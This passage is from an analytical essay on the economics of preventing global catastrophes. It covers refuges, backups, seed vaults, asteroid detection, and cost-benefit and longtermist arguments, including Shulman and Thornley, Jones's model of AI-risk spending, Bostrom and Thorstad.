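Baum's other main example is cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight. The particles fall out within about five to ten years, so someone has to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise quickly towards the level they would have reached without it, and people already weakened by one catastrophe would face another. Baum thinks civilisation might survive ordinary global warming but collapse under the two catastrophes combined. In that case, he says, it may be best not to spray,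 however painful the warming and however unlikely the interruption.

That goes too far, because it assumes ordinary warming could never destroy civilisation. Baum himself describes scenarios in which much of the world's land would sometimes be too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors. He is more persuasive when he says warming is not yet bad enough to justify the risk, and that cutting emissions would help in either case. People would be less tempted to take a desperate gamble if warming were less severe.

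### What a second copy is worth

A backup is a safety measure with its own cost. Suppose an archive has a 1% chance of being destroyed. If a second copy has the same risk, and the two risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%.

Now suppose that a tenth of each copy's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a flood that reaches both buildings. The chance of losing both is then 0.1% from the flood plus 0.9% × 0.9% from separate accidents, or about 0.11%. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Here it makes losing both copies about eleven times as likely as it would be if their risks were entirely separate.

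| Copies | No shared cause | A hundredth of the risk shared | A tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Two | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.11% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.10% |

If losing the whole archive would cost £1 billion, and a tenth of the risk is shared, the second copy is worth up to £8.9 million. A third copy in the same valley is worth only about £80,000. Moving the second copy uphill instead, so that only a hundredth of the risk is shared, is worth about £880,000. Once there are two copies, making them more independent is usually a better use of money than adding a third.

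Before the famine of the nineteenth century, Ireland had a vast number of potato plants, but their risks were not independent. So many were of the same variety that one disease could destroy them. Taleb and colleagues use the case to show how monoculture raises the risk of ruin. They recommend building barriers that stop a failure from spreading and dividing exposure equally among many unrelated sources of risk.

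Someone also has to replace lost copies. If two independent copies each have a 1% chance of being lost each year, and nobody replaces them, both will almost certainly be gone within 1,000 years. If someone replaces any lost copy within the year, the chance of losing both during those 1,000 years is about 10%.

### Refuges on Earth

A backup for humanity would be a group of people protected in a refuge through a global catastrophe so that they could rebuild afterwards. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, want the refuge to be self-sufficient, secret and permanently occupied, because a catastrophe may come without warning. Their ideal is a refuge completely cut off from the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space. An underground refuge would have to store, grow or synthesise enough food and get rid of its waste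 heat.

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, explains that a refuge is worthwhile only if a global catastrophe happens, the people in the refuge survive it, and they can help civilisation recover when people outside could not. Most catastrophes fail one of these conditions. Earthquakes and hurricanes are too small. A hostile AI, or a physics accident that destroyed the planet, would kill the people in the refuge too. After an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, many people elsewhere would at first survive, and the few in a refuge would add little to the world's stock of food and skills. Beckstead found only two cases in which a refuge might plausibly hold the sole survivors of a period of intense destruction: a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, and bombs designed to cover the world in long-lasting radioactive cobalt.

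Some people already live in something like a refuge. Beckstead mentions Swiss bunkers stocked with four and a half months of food, and nuclear submarines with crews of over 100 that can stay underwater for more than 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern technology. These groups have different weaknesses, which makes them better backups for each other than identical bunkers would be. They also reduce the value of a new refuge, since it helps only if all of them fail.

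Islands can keep out many diseases, and some isolated communities have survived on them for thousands of years. But *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2018) notes that they are vulnerable to tsunamis and to infections carried by birds. A refuge doesn't have to be small or remote. A study by Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams, reported in the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022), found that China and Western Australia both served as successful refuges during the first two years of Covid-19. China has many land borders and over a billion people. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges*, both places were highly motivated to keep the virus out. While the paper was under review, China was struggling to contain the Omicron variant and Western Australia decided to open its border. People would be more motivated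 to keep out a virus that killed most of those it infected, but a single failure would matter far more.

A bunker saves very few people now alive, while a whole country that keeps a disease out saves many. Suppose a refuge for 100 people costs $1 billion over its lifetime, and there is a 1% chance they will need it. The refuge then saves one life in expectation for $1 billion, about a hundred times what the $10 million value of a statistical life would justify.

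The case for the refuge has to rest on preserving the species. A group of 100 might be enough, because fewer than 100 founders may have populated the Americas, according to work that Beckstead quotes. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe, a 50% chance that the people in the refuge would survive and rebuild, and a 2% chance that nobody else would. The refuge then has a 1-in-10,000 chance of saving humanity, and it is worth $1 billion if humanity's survival, beyond the lives of people now alive, is worth at least $10 trillion, or about a month of world output. The chance that nobody else would survive matters much more than the cost of construction. If that chance is one in a million instead of 2%, the required value rises to more than 1,500 years of output.

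In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley suggest paying for refuges out of what citizens would willingly give for humanity's long-term future. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think would be enough for extensive refuges. But political leaders with a safe place to hide might take more risks with everyone else's lives.

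### Stores of food and knowledge

People outside a refuge will need food if dust or smoke blocks the sun. A year of grain for 100 people weighs about 22 tonnes and fits on a lorry. For 8 billion people, it would weigh about 1.75 billion tonnes and cost over $500 billion at $300 a tonne, excluding storage. A reserve that size could save billions of people now alive, which no bunker could do. But it is more than half of a year's world harvest, and buying it quickly would raise food prices and starve some of the people it was meant to protect. Building up the reserve over decades would reduce that danger but leave people less protected in the meantime.

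Stores of seeds and knowledge are much cheaper. Norway built the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which keeps duplicate seeds from seed banks around the world inside an Arctic mountain, for about $9 million. In 2015 scientists made the first withdrawal, after the war in Syria cut them off from their collection near Aleppo. They grew plants from the seeds and later returned fresh seeds to the vault. The backup worked because Svalbard was far from the war and people elsewhere knew how to use the seeds. A library or seed store can't save humanity if nobody is left to use it, but it could help any surviving group recover faster.

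### Settlements beyond Earth

A self-sufficient settlement on Mars could survive the destruction of the Earth, which no refuge on Earth could do. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Catastrophe | Sealed refuge on Earth | Self-sufficient settlement beyond Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Survives if people are inside in time | Survives if no infected traveller arrives |
| Asteroid, supervolcano or nuclear winter | Survives while it can feed itself | Survives |
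| Lasting damage to the climate or atmosphere | Little help unless it can stay sealed | Survives |
| Hostile AI more capable than humans | Probably lost | Probably lost |
| Destruction of the Earth | Lost | Survives unless the cause also reaches it |

The argument for space settlement depends mostly on the settlement being self-sufficient. If it needed medicines, computer chips or spare parts from Earth, it would fail within a few years of a catastrophe there. The International Space Station cost more than $100 billion and usually houses about seven people, who depend on regular deliveries. Nobody has a reliable estimate for a self-sufficient settlement, but it would surely cost many times more.

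Baum concludes that protection against catastrophes does not justify investing in space colonies yet, because refuges on Earth are more cost-effective. Baum and colleagues suggest adding refuges to space missions that governments or companies would pay for anyway. The extra cost might then be justified, even if the cost of a whole settlement would not be. The main advantage of a refuge in space is its independence from disasters on Earth, but an early outpost would have little of it. For the same money, people could build many refuges on Earth, or reduce the chance of the catastrophe, which would also protect the billions of people who could never move to Mars.

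## How much would ordinary cost-benefit analysis pay to prevent a global catastrophe?

An asteroid search or a better vaccine programme, unlike a bunker, would protect billions of people alive today. Officials can price that protection with the value of a statistical life, as they would for a crash barrier. Several economists and philosophers have done this, and most conclude that governments should spend far more on it than they do, even if they count only the benefits to their own living citizens.

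### Asteroids

The American judge Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroids in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). He considered an asteroid two kilometres wide that would kill 1.5 billion people and had about a 1 in 250,000 chance of striking in any year. At $2 million per life, the loss would be $3 quadrillion. Insurance Journal (2017) multiplies this loss by the annual probability to get an expected loss of $12 billion a year, and compares this with the roughly $50 million a year spent on asteroid defence.

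When Posner wrote, the spending was only about $4 million a year. He also worked out how low the yearly chance of impact would have to be for that to be the right amount to spend against a loss of $3 quadrillion. The answer was about 1 in 750 million, and the real chance was 3,000 times higher.

In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) agrees that the world was spending too little on asteroids but criticises Posner's method. Posner cut the value of a life to $50,000 for risks below one in a million a year. He therefore valued the loss from an asteroid that killed all 6 billion people at $600 trillion, even after doubling the death toll to allow for future people. This was a fifth of the loss from the smaller asteroid.

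Parson's more important objection is that Posner compared spending with the whole expected loss, as Hand's formula does, and ignored how far the spending would lower the risk. Suppose that raising spending by 1% lowers the probability by *a*%. The best amount to spend is then

*a* × probability × loss

If *a* is 0.1, a government should spend only a tenth of the expected loss that remains.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated the cost of an asteroid defence at about $2.50 per year of life saved. The figure is so low because Matheny counted everyone who might live in the future if humanity survives.

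The search for asteroids looks worthwhile without them. By 2021 astronomers had spent roughly $600 million and tracked over 95% of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Before they looked, there was about a 1 in 5,000 chance that one would hit within a century, killing perhaps 1.9 billion people. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, assumes that early warning would give a 5% chance of preventing those deaths. On that assumption, the search saved 19,000 expected lives at about $31,600 each. The 5% is a placeholder, but even if the chance were 1 in 600, each expected life saved would have cost less than $1 million.

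Finishing the search is less cost-effective, because the remaining risk is only about 1 in 120,000 per century. Newberry estimates that it would cost about $75,000 per life saved, but that figure leaves out the 5%. Including it raises the cost to about $1.5 million, which is still well below what American agencies pay to prevent a death.

### A programme for the United States

Shulman and Thornley make a similar calculation for the American government and three other dangers: nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their programme would run for ten years and cost less than $400 billion, and they expect it to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value it in four steps:

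1. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so a global catastrophe would kill at least five in nine. Lowering its probability by 0.1 points lowers each person's chance of dying by about 0.055 points, or 1 in 1,800.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
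4. The government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only at the end of the decade. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion.

The programme therefore produces about $1.60 in benefits for every dollar spent. About four fifths of the years of life it saves would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share alone is worth $517 billion.

The value of life and the discount rate come from government guidance, and Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures for both. The figure of 0.1 points is their own judgment. They ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds that match what we know of ours in 2025, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. Their best guess is 0.5 points, which would make the programme worth more than five times its cost.

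How plausible such a reduction is depends on how large the risk is to begin with. The estimates used here come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over 100 years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. To cut the ten-year risk by 0.1 percentage points, the programme would have to remove about a twentieth of it, and to cut it by 0.5 points, more than a quarter. If the risk were a tenth as large, even a cut of 0.1 points would mean removing more than half of it.

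Ord's figures also don't quite measure the right thing. His 10% for AI is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which could leave people alive but permanently powerless. Some researchers doubt that smoke from a nuclear war would block enough sunlight to starve billions. On the other hand, his 3% leaves out pandemics that would kill billions but that humanity would recover from.

The table shows how far the programme must lower the decade's risk to be worth $400 billion under different assumptions.

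| Assumptions | Value of a 0.1-point cut | Break-even cut |
|---|---|---|
| $7 million per life, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | 0.06 points |
| The same, only Americans alive today | $517 billion | 0.08 points |
| $7 million per life, 3% discount rate | $945 billion | 0.04 points |
| $11.8 million per life, 3% discount rate | $1.6 trillion | 0.03 points |
| $100,000 per healthy year, 7% discount rate | $412 billion | 0.10 points |
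| $50,000 per healthy year, 7% discount rate | $206 billion | 0.19 points |

The programme passes in every row at Shulman and Thornley's best guess of 0.5 points. At their minimum of 0.1 points, it fails with the lowest value for a healthy year and barely passes with the next lowest.

The programme is also a bundle, like the factory's valves and cooling system, and its parts should be judged separately. About $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion total is for biological threats, including $122 billion for a network that would check waterways and sewage for new pathogens. Nuclear and AI measures get up to $10 billion each. If cutting the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, $10 billion of AI work would pay for itself by lowering that risk by 1 in 65,000. The monitoring network would need to lower it by about 1 in 5,300.

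The biological measures can be justified without guessing at unprecedented disasters. Cutler and Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad comes about once a century, the risk is 1% a year, and lowering it by a fifth is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. The assumption that they would prevent one such pandemic in five is still a judgment, but researchers can check it against real outbreaks. This is the strongest part of Shulman and Thornley's case, and it covers more than nine tenths of the listed spending.

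### Does the value of a statistical life still apply?

The value of a statistical life doesn't apply to large risks of death, but here each American's risk falls by only 1 in 1,800. That reduction is larger than those in most wage studies, but still small enough for the measure to apply. Americans could also afford the $400 billion, which is about $1,200 per person, or $120 a year for ten years.

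A global catastrophe differs from a road accident mainly in that it endangers everyone at once. Wage studies measure how much extra pay workers want for taking a risk to themselves when the rest of the world would survive. People might pay more to prevent a disaster that would also kill their children and friends. The London Underground survey found little support for spending more per death prevented when many people would die at once, but a train crash leaves most of the victims' families and their city intact.

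Shulman and Thornley suggest another reason to place a higher value on preventing deaths in a global catastrophe. American and British officials have at times recommended a higher value for preventing deaths from cancer than from accidents, because dying of cancer is usually more unpleasant, and starving in a nuclear winter would also be more unpleasant. Nobody has measured how much more people would pay to avoid a global catastrophe, but the ordinary figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

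### How much of its income should a country spend?

Shulman and Thornley test one programme. The economist Charles Jones asks how much a country should spend in total on the risk that advanced AI kills everyone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop AI whatever happens. (A later section covers his earlier work on how much risk is worth accepting for faster growth.)

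In his model, a typical person divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and spending *x* on safety. At the end of the period everyone dies with probability δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × *V*

Here *u*(*c*) is the utility of consumption now, *V* is the utility of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it for being in the future. The person is entirely selfish. At the best choice, giving up another dollar of consumption would cost exactly as much utility as it gained through a better chance of survival. Rearranging that condition gives

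*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*

where *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk that remains, and *v* is the value of the person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. This is Parson's correction to Posner, expressed as a share of income.

An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones takes 1% as a reasonable benchmark for the risk and assumes that η is at least 0.01. The rough result is

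0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The effectiveness of spending changes with the amount spent, so Jones also solves a fuller version. In his baseline, the danger comes after ten years, half of the 1% risk is unavoidable, and spending a full year's GDP would halve the rest. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That share is much higher than 1.8% because η is 0.275 instead of 0.01.

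Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in the other third. It is roughly zero when

ξ × *T* × *W* < 1

Here ξ is the share of the avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years of spending, and *W* is what people would pay to remove all the avoidable risk, measured in years of income. In the baseline, the product of the three is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3, and people should spend nothing because it is below 1. A fivefold drop in effectiveness would also bring it below 1.

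Jones told Gilson (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now." Gilson puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

However, the 15.8% is too high for Jones's own inputs. Over ten years it adds up to 1.58 years of income, or about $88,000 per person at $56,000 a year. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million per life is worth about $33,000. Other versions of the model have the same problem:

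| Case | Yearly spending, % of GDP | Total cost, years of income | Fall in risk, points | Value of that fall, years of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 1.58 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 2.32 | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5 | 1.25 | 0.43 | 0.8 |

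The mismatch arises because the model includes ten years of spending when it calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when it calculates the cost. Without the extra factor of ten, the test for zero spending gives 0.3 in the baseline instead of 3, so the best amount to spend is zero. The rough 1.8% is also a share of one year's income, or 0.18% a year when spread over ten years.

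Jones may still be right that governments spend too little, because his assumption about effectiveness is a guess and arguably a pessimistic one. He assumes that $31 trillion would only halve the avoidable risk. Shulman and Thornley's minimum estimate for their own programme implies that each dollar would reduce risk more than 20 times as much. If spending on AI safety were that effective, optimal spending in the corrected model would be about 1.3% of GDP a year. The answer therefore ranges from nothing to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, depending on how effective the spending is, which nobody has measured. The first few billion dollars are much easier to justify than large percentages of GDP, since they would go to the most promising work.

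### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones supports his large figures with the example of the pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He suggests that similar spending could be worthwhile if experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. He admits the comparison has many limits. The pandemic was fairly short, and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In earlier work with Hall and Klenow, he calculated that Americans would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming it would kill 0.44% of them.

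Also, much of the 4% came from people's own caution, so nobody chose it as a budget. The 0.3% is roughly the share of people who died despite the precautions, but a cost-benefit analysis needs the deaths that the precautions prevented.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari praises Jones for tackling an important problem with little data, but questions the comparison with Covid-19. Covid-19 clearly killed individual people, and the costs of responding to it were well defined. It is less clear what spending on AI risk would buy. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, so a country can't choose its safety budget separately from the speed of progress. If a safety rule delays a useful medical system by a year, the lost benefit is part of the rule's cost, even though it doesn't appear in any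 budget.

Lashkari also doubts the estimates of the risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. People tend to overstate small probabilities when asked to estimate them. Jones's 1% is well below those medians, which leaves room for some exaggeration, but the survey can't show that even 1% is right.

Lashkari also asks how to allow for ambiguity about the probabilities. Caution alone doesn't settle how much to spend. A planner who assumes the highest plausible risk might spend more, but one who is equally pessimistic about whether safety research works would spend less. Lashkari adds that people learn about the danger as they adopt the technology. Jones's model has a single decision at the start, while a real government could begin with a modest budget and expand whatever turns out to work.

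### Why large projects can't be judged one at a time

A country that spent a tenth of its income on AI safety would have less left for preventing pandemics. Martin and Pindyck's example from the first section shows why this matters. Two catastrophes would each halve future consumption, and averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and later. Welfare is the utility of today's consumption plus the utility of later consumption, where utility is −1 divided by consumption.

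| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Averting both is better than averting neither, but averting just one is best.

If only one catastrophe threatened society, people would give up at most 33% of their consumption to avert it. If a second were also coming, they would give up as much as 40% to avert the first, because the second would make them poorer, and poorer people gain more from each extra unit of consumption. An analyst who studies one danger in isolation can therefore undervalue protection against it. But once society has averted one catastrophe, it faces only the other and is again willing to give up at most a third of its remaining consumption, so a price of 35% is slightly too high for averting the second.

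Officials have to compare combinations of projects, because dealing with the worst catastrophe first and then considering the others can lead to the wrong choice. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first. Averting all three would be better than averting only the first, but the best choice is to avert the second and third and leave the first.

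This matters for spending on the scale that Jones considers, but it isn't a serious problem for Shulman and Thornley's programme, which would cost about 0.13% of American GDP a year.

### What the method leaves out

Cost-benefit analysis can't show whether the spending will work. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of their nuclear measures. If their whole programme had an even chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and otherwise did nothing, the expected reduction would be 0.05 points, and the programme would narrowly fail the cost-benefit test. If it could also make a catastrophe more likely, for instance through research that a terrorist could misuse, officials would have to subtract the added risk.

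National cost-benefit analyses usually leave out foreigners. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 5 million expected lives worldwide, but the US analysis counts fewer than 4% of them. Small countries count an even smaller share. A country of 5 million people that valued its citizens' lives at the American figure would pay less than $10 billion for the same reduction, so it would never fund the programme alone. If every country waits for others to pay, the world will spend too little. Shulman and Thornley imagine a $1 trillion measure that would also lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It would cost too much for the United States alone but would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

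The method also gives little or no weight to people who are not yet born. It therefore treats a catastrophe that kills everyone as only about 1% worse than one that kills 99% of people. Alexandrie and Eden note in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?* that many measures against catastrophes probably pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But they add that in the usual argument for giving extinction special priority, future people's welfare is not discounted just because it comes later.

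Even a little concern for future generations can change the result. Jones adds a single future generation, as large as the present population, and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today. That triples the value of survival. The best amount to spend rises from 15.8% of GDP a year to 29.5% in his baseline, and from nothing to about 2.7% in the corrected version.

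## Do future generations justify any cost?

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that human extinction would be far worse than a catastrophe that 1% of people survive, though ordinary cost-benefit analysis makes little distinction between the two. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million more. But Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the 80 million survivors could rebuild and their descendants might flourish for a very long time.

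People's views on extinction depend on whether they have the long-term future in mind. In a 2019 survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, which Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% among those asked to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% among those asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

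### Astronomical waste

In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", Nick Bostrom tried to estimate what would be lost if humanity went extinct. He assumed that each of the roughly 10 trillion stars in our local supercluster of galaxies could support 10 billion people. On those figures, every second of delay in settling the stars means that more than 10 trillion people never live.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though that argument seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If a settled future would last a billion years, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or a delay of about 10 million years. A longer future would justify a longer delay. He later proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok",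 which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

These results follow from maximising expected value and three ethical premises. A life counts equally whenever it occurs, more good lives are better than fewer, and value adds up without limit, so the second trillion happy lives add as much as the first. Bostrom's argument also requires that most future lives be worth living and that humanity have a good chance of lasting for billions of years if it survives its present dangers.

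Shulman and Thornley object that the argument would justify too much sacrifice. Suppose 8 billion people would live on Earth at any time for the next billion years. A measure that cut the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save 8 billion expected years of life, which is one year for each person now alive. If only the total matters, everyone should be willing to give up a year of life for that reduction. With Bostrom's stars, a reduction of about one in 10<sup>22</sup> would be enough to justify the same sacrifice.

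A government that accepted the argument might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from any technology with even a very small existential risk. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for further precautions. Shulman and Thornley also criticise a less obvious form of the same mistake, in which an analyst counts all future people when calculating the cost per year of life saved, then compares the result with the limit governments use for present patients. Readers may be tempted to make that comparison with Matheny's asteroid estimate of $2.50 per year of life.

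### If the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad questions the factual claims rather than the ethics. People who say that reducing existential risk has astronomical value often also say that the risk is high. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he shows that high risk usually undermines the claim of astronomical value.

Let *v* be the value of a century of human life, and *r* the chance that humanity dies out in any given century. If both stay constant, the expected value of the future is

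*v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

With a 20% risk per century, this comes to only four centuries' worth of value. With a risk of 0.1%, it comes to 999.

Now suppose a measure removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century by *f* × *r*. Surviving the century is worth *v* / *r*, which includes this century and the expected value of all later ones. The measure is therefore worth

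*f* × *r* × *v* / *r* = *f* × *v*

The value of cutting this century's extinction risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is higher, a safety measure is more likely to prevent an extinction, but the future it saves is shorter. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. Eight billion people live a total of 800 billion years in a century, so removing a trillionth of this century's risk would be worth about ten months of one person's life.

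Counting future generations would justify a much larger safety budget, but not unlimited sacrifice. At a 20% risk of extinction, surviving this century is worth 500 years of human life, whereas people now alive have about 40 years left on average. Including future generations therefore makes preventing extinction about 12 times as valuable.

Thorstad also tries assumptions more favorable to longtermists, who are especially concerned with how humanity's distant future goes. Suppose the second century from now is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Removing 10% of this century's risk is then worth 50*v* if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 0.5*v* if it is 20%. If all centuries are instead equally valuable, a measure that cut a constant 20% risk by 10% in every future century would be worth only 0.56*v*.

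The large values return if the risk is high now but soon falls and stays low, an idea known as the "time of perils". If the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries and the risk afterwards is *q* per century, the measure is worth roughly

*f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v* / *q*

The table gives Thorstad's figures, in centuries of human life, for the value of removing 10% of this century's risk when each dangerous century has a 20% risk.

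| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Bostrom's result holds only if the future is far safer than any in the table. For humanity to last a billion years on average, the risk would have to fall to about one in 10 million per century. Toby Ord puts the risk from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at 1 in 10,000 per century. If people eliminated every danger they create but none of the natural ones, humanity would last about a million years on average. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of 10,000 years, rather than Bostrom's 10 million.

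### Will the risk fall?

People may become wiser, which is one reason to expect the risk to fall. Ord compares humanity to a child and expects humanity to grow more prudent, patient and united. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained why this should happen soon or how it would make the risk so low. If a country with 5% of the world's population began to act for everyone, it would be protecting 20 times as many people, but that improvement is far too small to produce the required fall in risk.

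Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) makes a more specific economic argument. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should move more workers and research into safety. In his model, this can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers it one of the best arguments available, but points out that the danger in the model comes from consumption, while most people who fear extinction worry about new technology. Safety research can create dangers too, since a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could push one towards it. The model also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, which governments have not done so far.

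Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but natural causes account for very little of the one-in-six risk that Ord estimates for this century. Settlements many light years apart might survive man-made disasters too, though building them would take thousands of years. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period.

His critics doubt that the risk could stay constant. A comment on the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argues that 10<sup>20</sup> people should be harder to wipe out than 10<sup>10</sup>. This is convincing if the extra people live far enough apart for their risks to be independent. Another post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, cites Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low chance of surviving for a billion years.

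The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell says that even a 1% credence in a time of perils, a dangerous period followed by much lower risk, is enough to make reducing risk now very valuable. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is one in 10 million, removing 10% of this century's risk is worth 160,000 centuries. A 1% chance of that is worth 1,600 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk never falls. Thorstad replies in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, on his blog Reflective Altruism, that choosing a probability like 1% does not replace evidence.

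He is right that assuming such a safe future requires an argument, but so does assuming a 20% risk that continues for thousands of years. Counting future generations may well make survival worth far more than 12 times its value to people now alive. Nobody knows how much more, and officials shouldn't base a budget on the estimate, because changing one guess can change it a thousandfold.

### Discounting future welfare

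Pure time preference goes further than discounting for higher future incomes, because it gives welfare itself less weight just for coming later. At 1% a year, an endless future with a constant population counts for only about as much as 100 undiscounted years, so its value is no longer astronomical.

At the same rate, a Roman in AD 26 should have valued one life in his own time above 400 million lives today. Many philosophers reject pure time preference because when someone is born seems no better a reason to discount their welfare than where they are born.

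Discounting for the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit is much easier to justify than pure time preference. A constant extinction risk of 20% per century amounts to about 0.22% a year. Thorstad therefore suggests that opponents of longtermism may not need pure time preference.

The assumed risk of extinction still matters a great deal. *Extinction risk and longtermism* compares the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year with Yew-Kwang Ng's suggestion that this is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally likely should expect humanity to last 5,500 years, the average of the 1,000 and 10,000 years those risks imply. A single risk of 0.018% a year gives the same expected lifespan, and it is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

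### The paradox of doom

If extinction risk is a reason to discount the future, people who learn that the risk is higher should discount the future more. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) concludes that a greater threat of extinction therefore weakens the incentive to prevent it.

In their model, *M* is the yearly chance of extinction and *m* is the yearly chance that a person dies of something else. A selfish person weights next year's welfare by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*). Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves, in a population where births replace deaths, weights it by 1 − *M*, because descendants can live on after that person dies but not after humanity goes extinct.

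Growiec and Prettner assume that the extinction risk is constant, that nothing people do will change it, and that people have no other reason to discount the future. They calculate how much weight people give to the future, not how much people would choose to spend on prevention. They allow an exception when people believe that a measure will lower the risk. This exception is very large because safety measures are meant to lower the risk.

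By Thorstad's result, removing all of one year's risk is worth one extra year whether *M* is 0.1% or 1%. But cutting one year's risk by 0.1 points is worth a full year when *M* is 0.1% and only a tenth of a year when it is 1%. A higher risk therefore weakens the incentive to make a cut of fixed size, but not the incentive to remove a fixed share of the risk. It also weakens the incentive to start slow projects, since a defence that takes 50 years to build has a 95% chance of being ready before extinction when *M* is 0.1% and a 61% chance when it is 1%.

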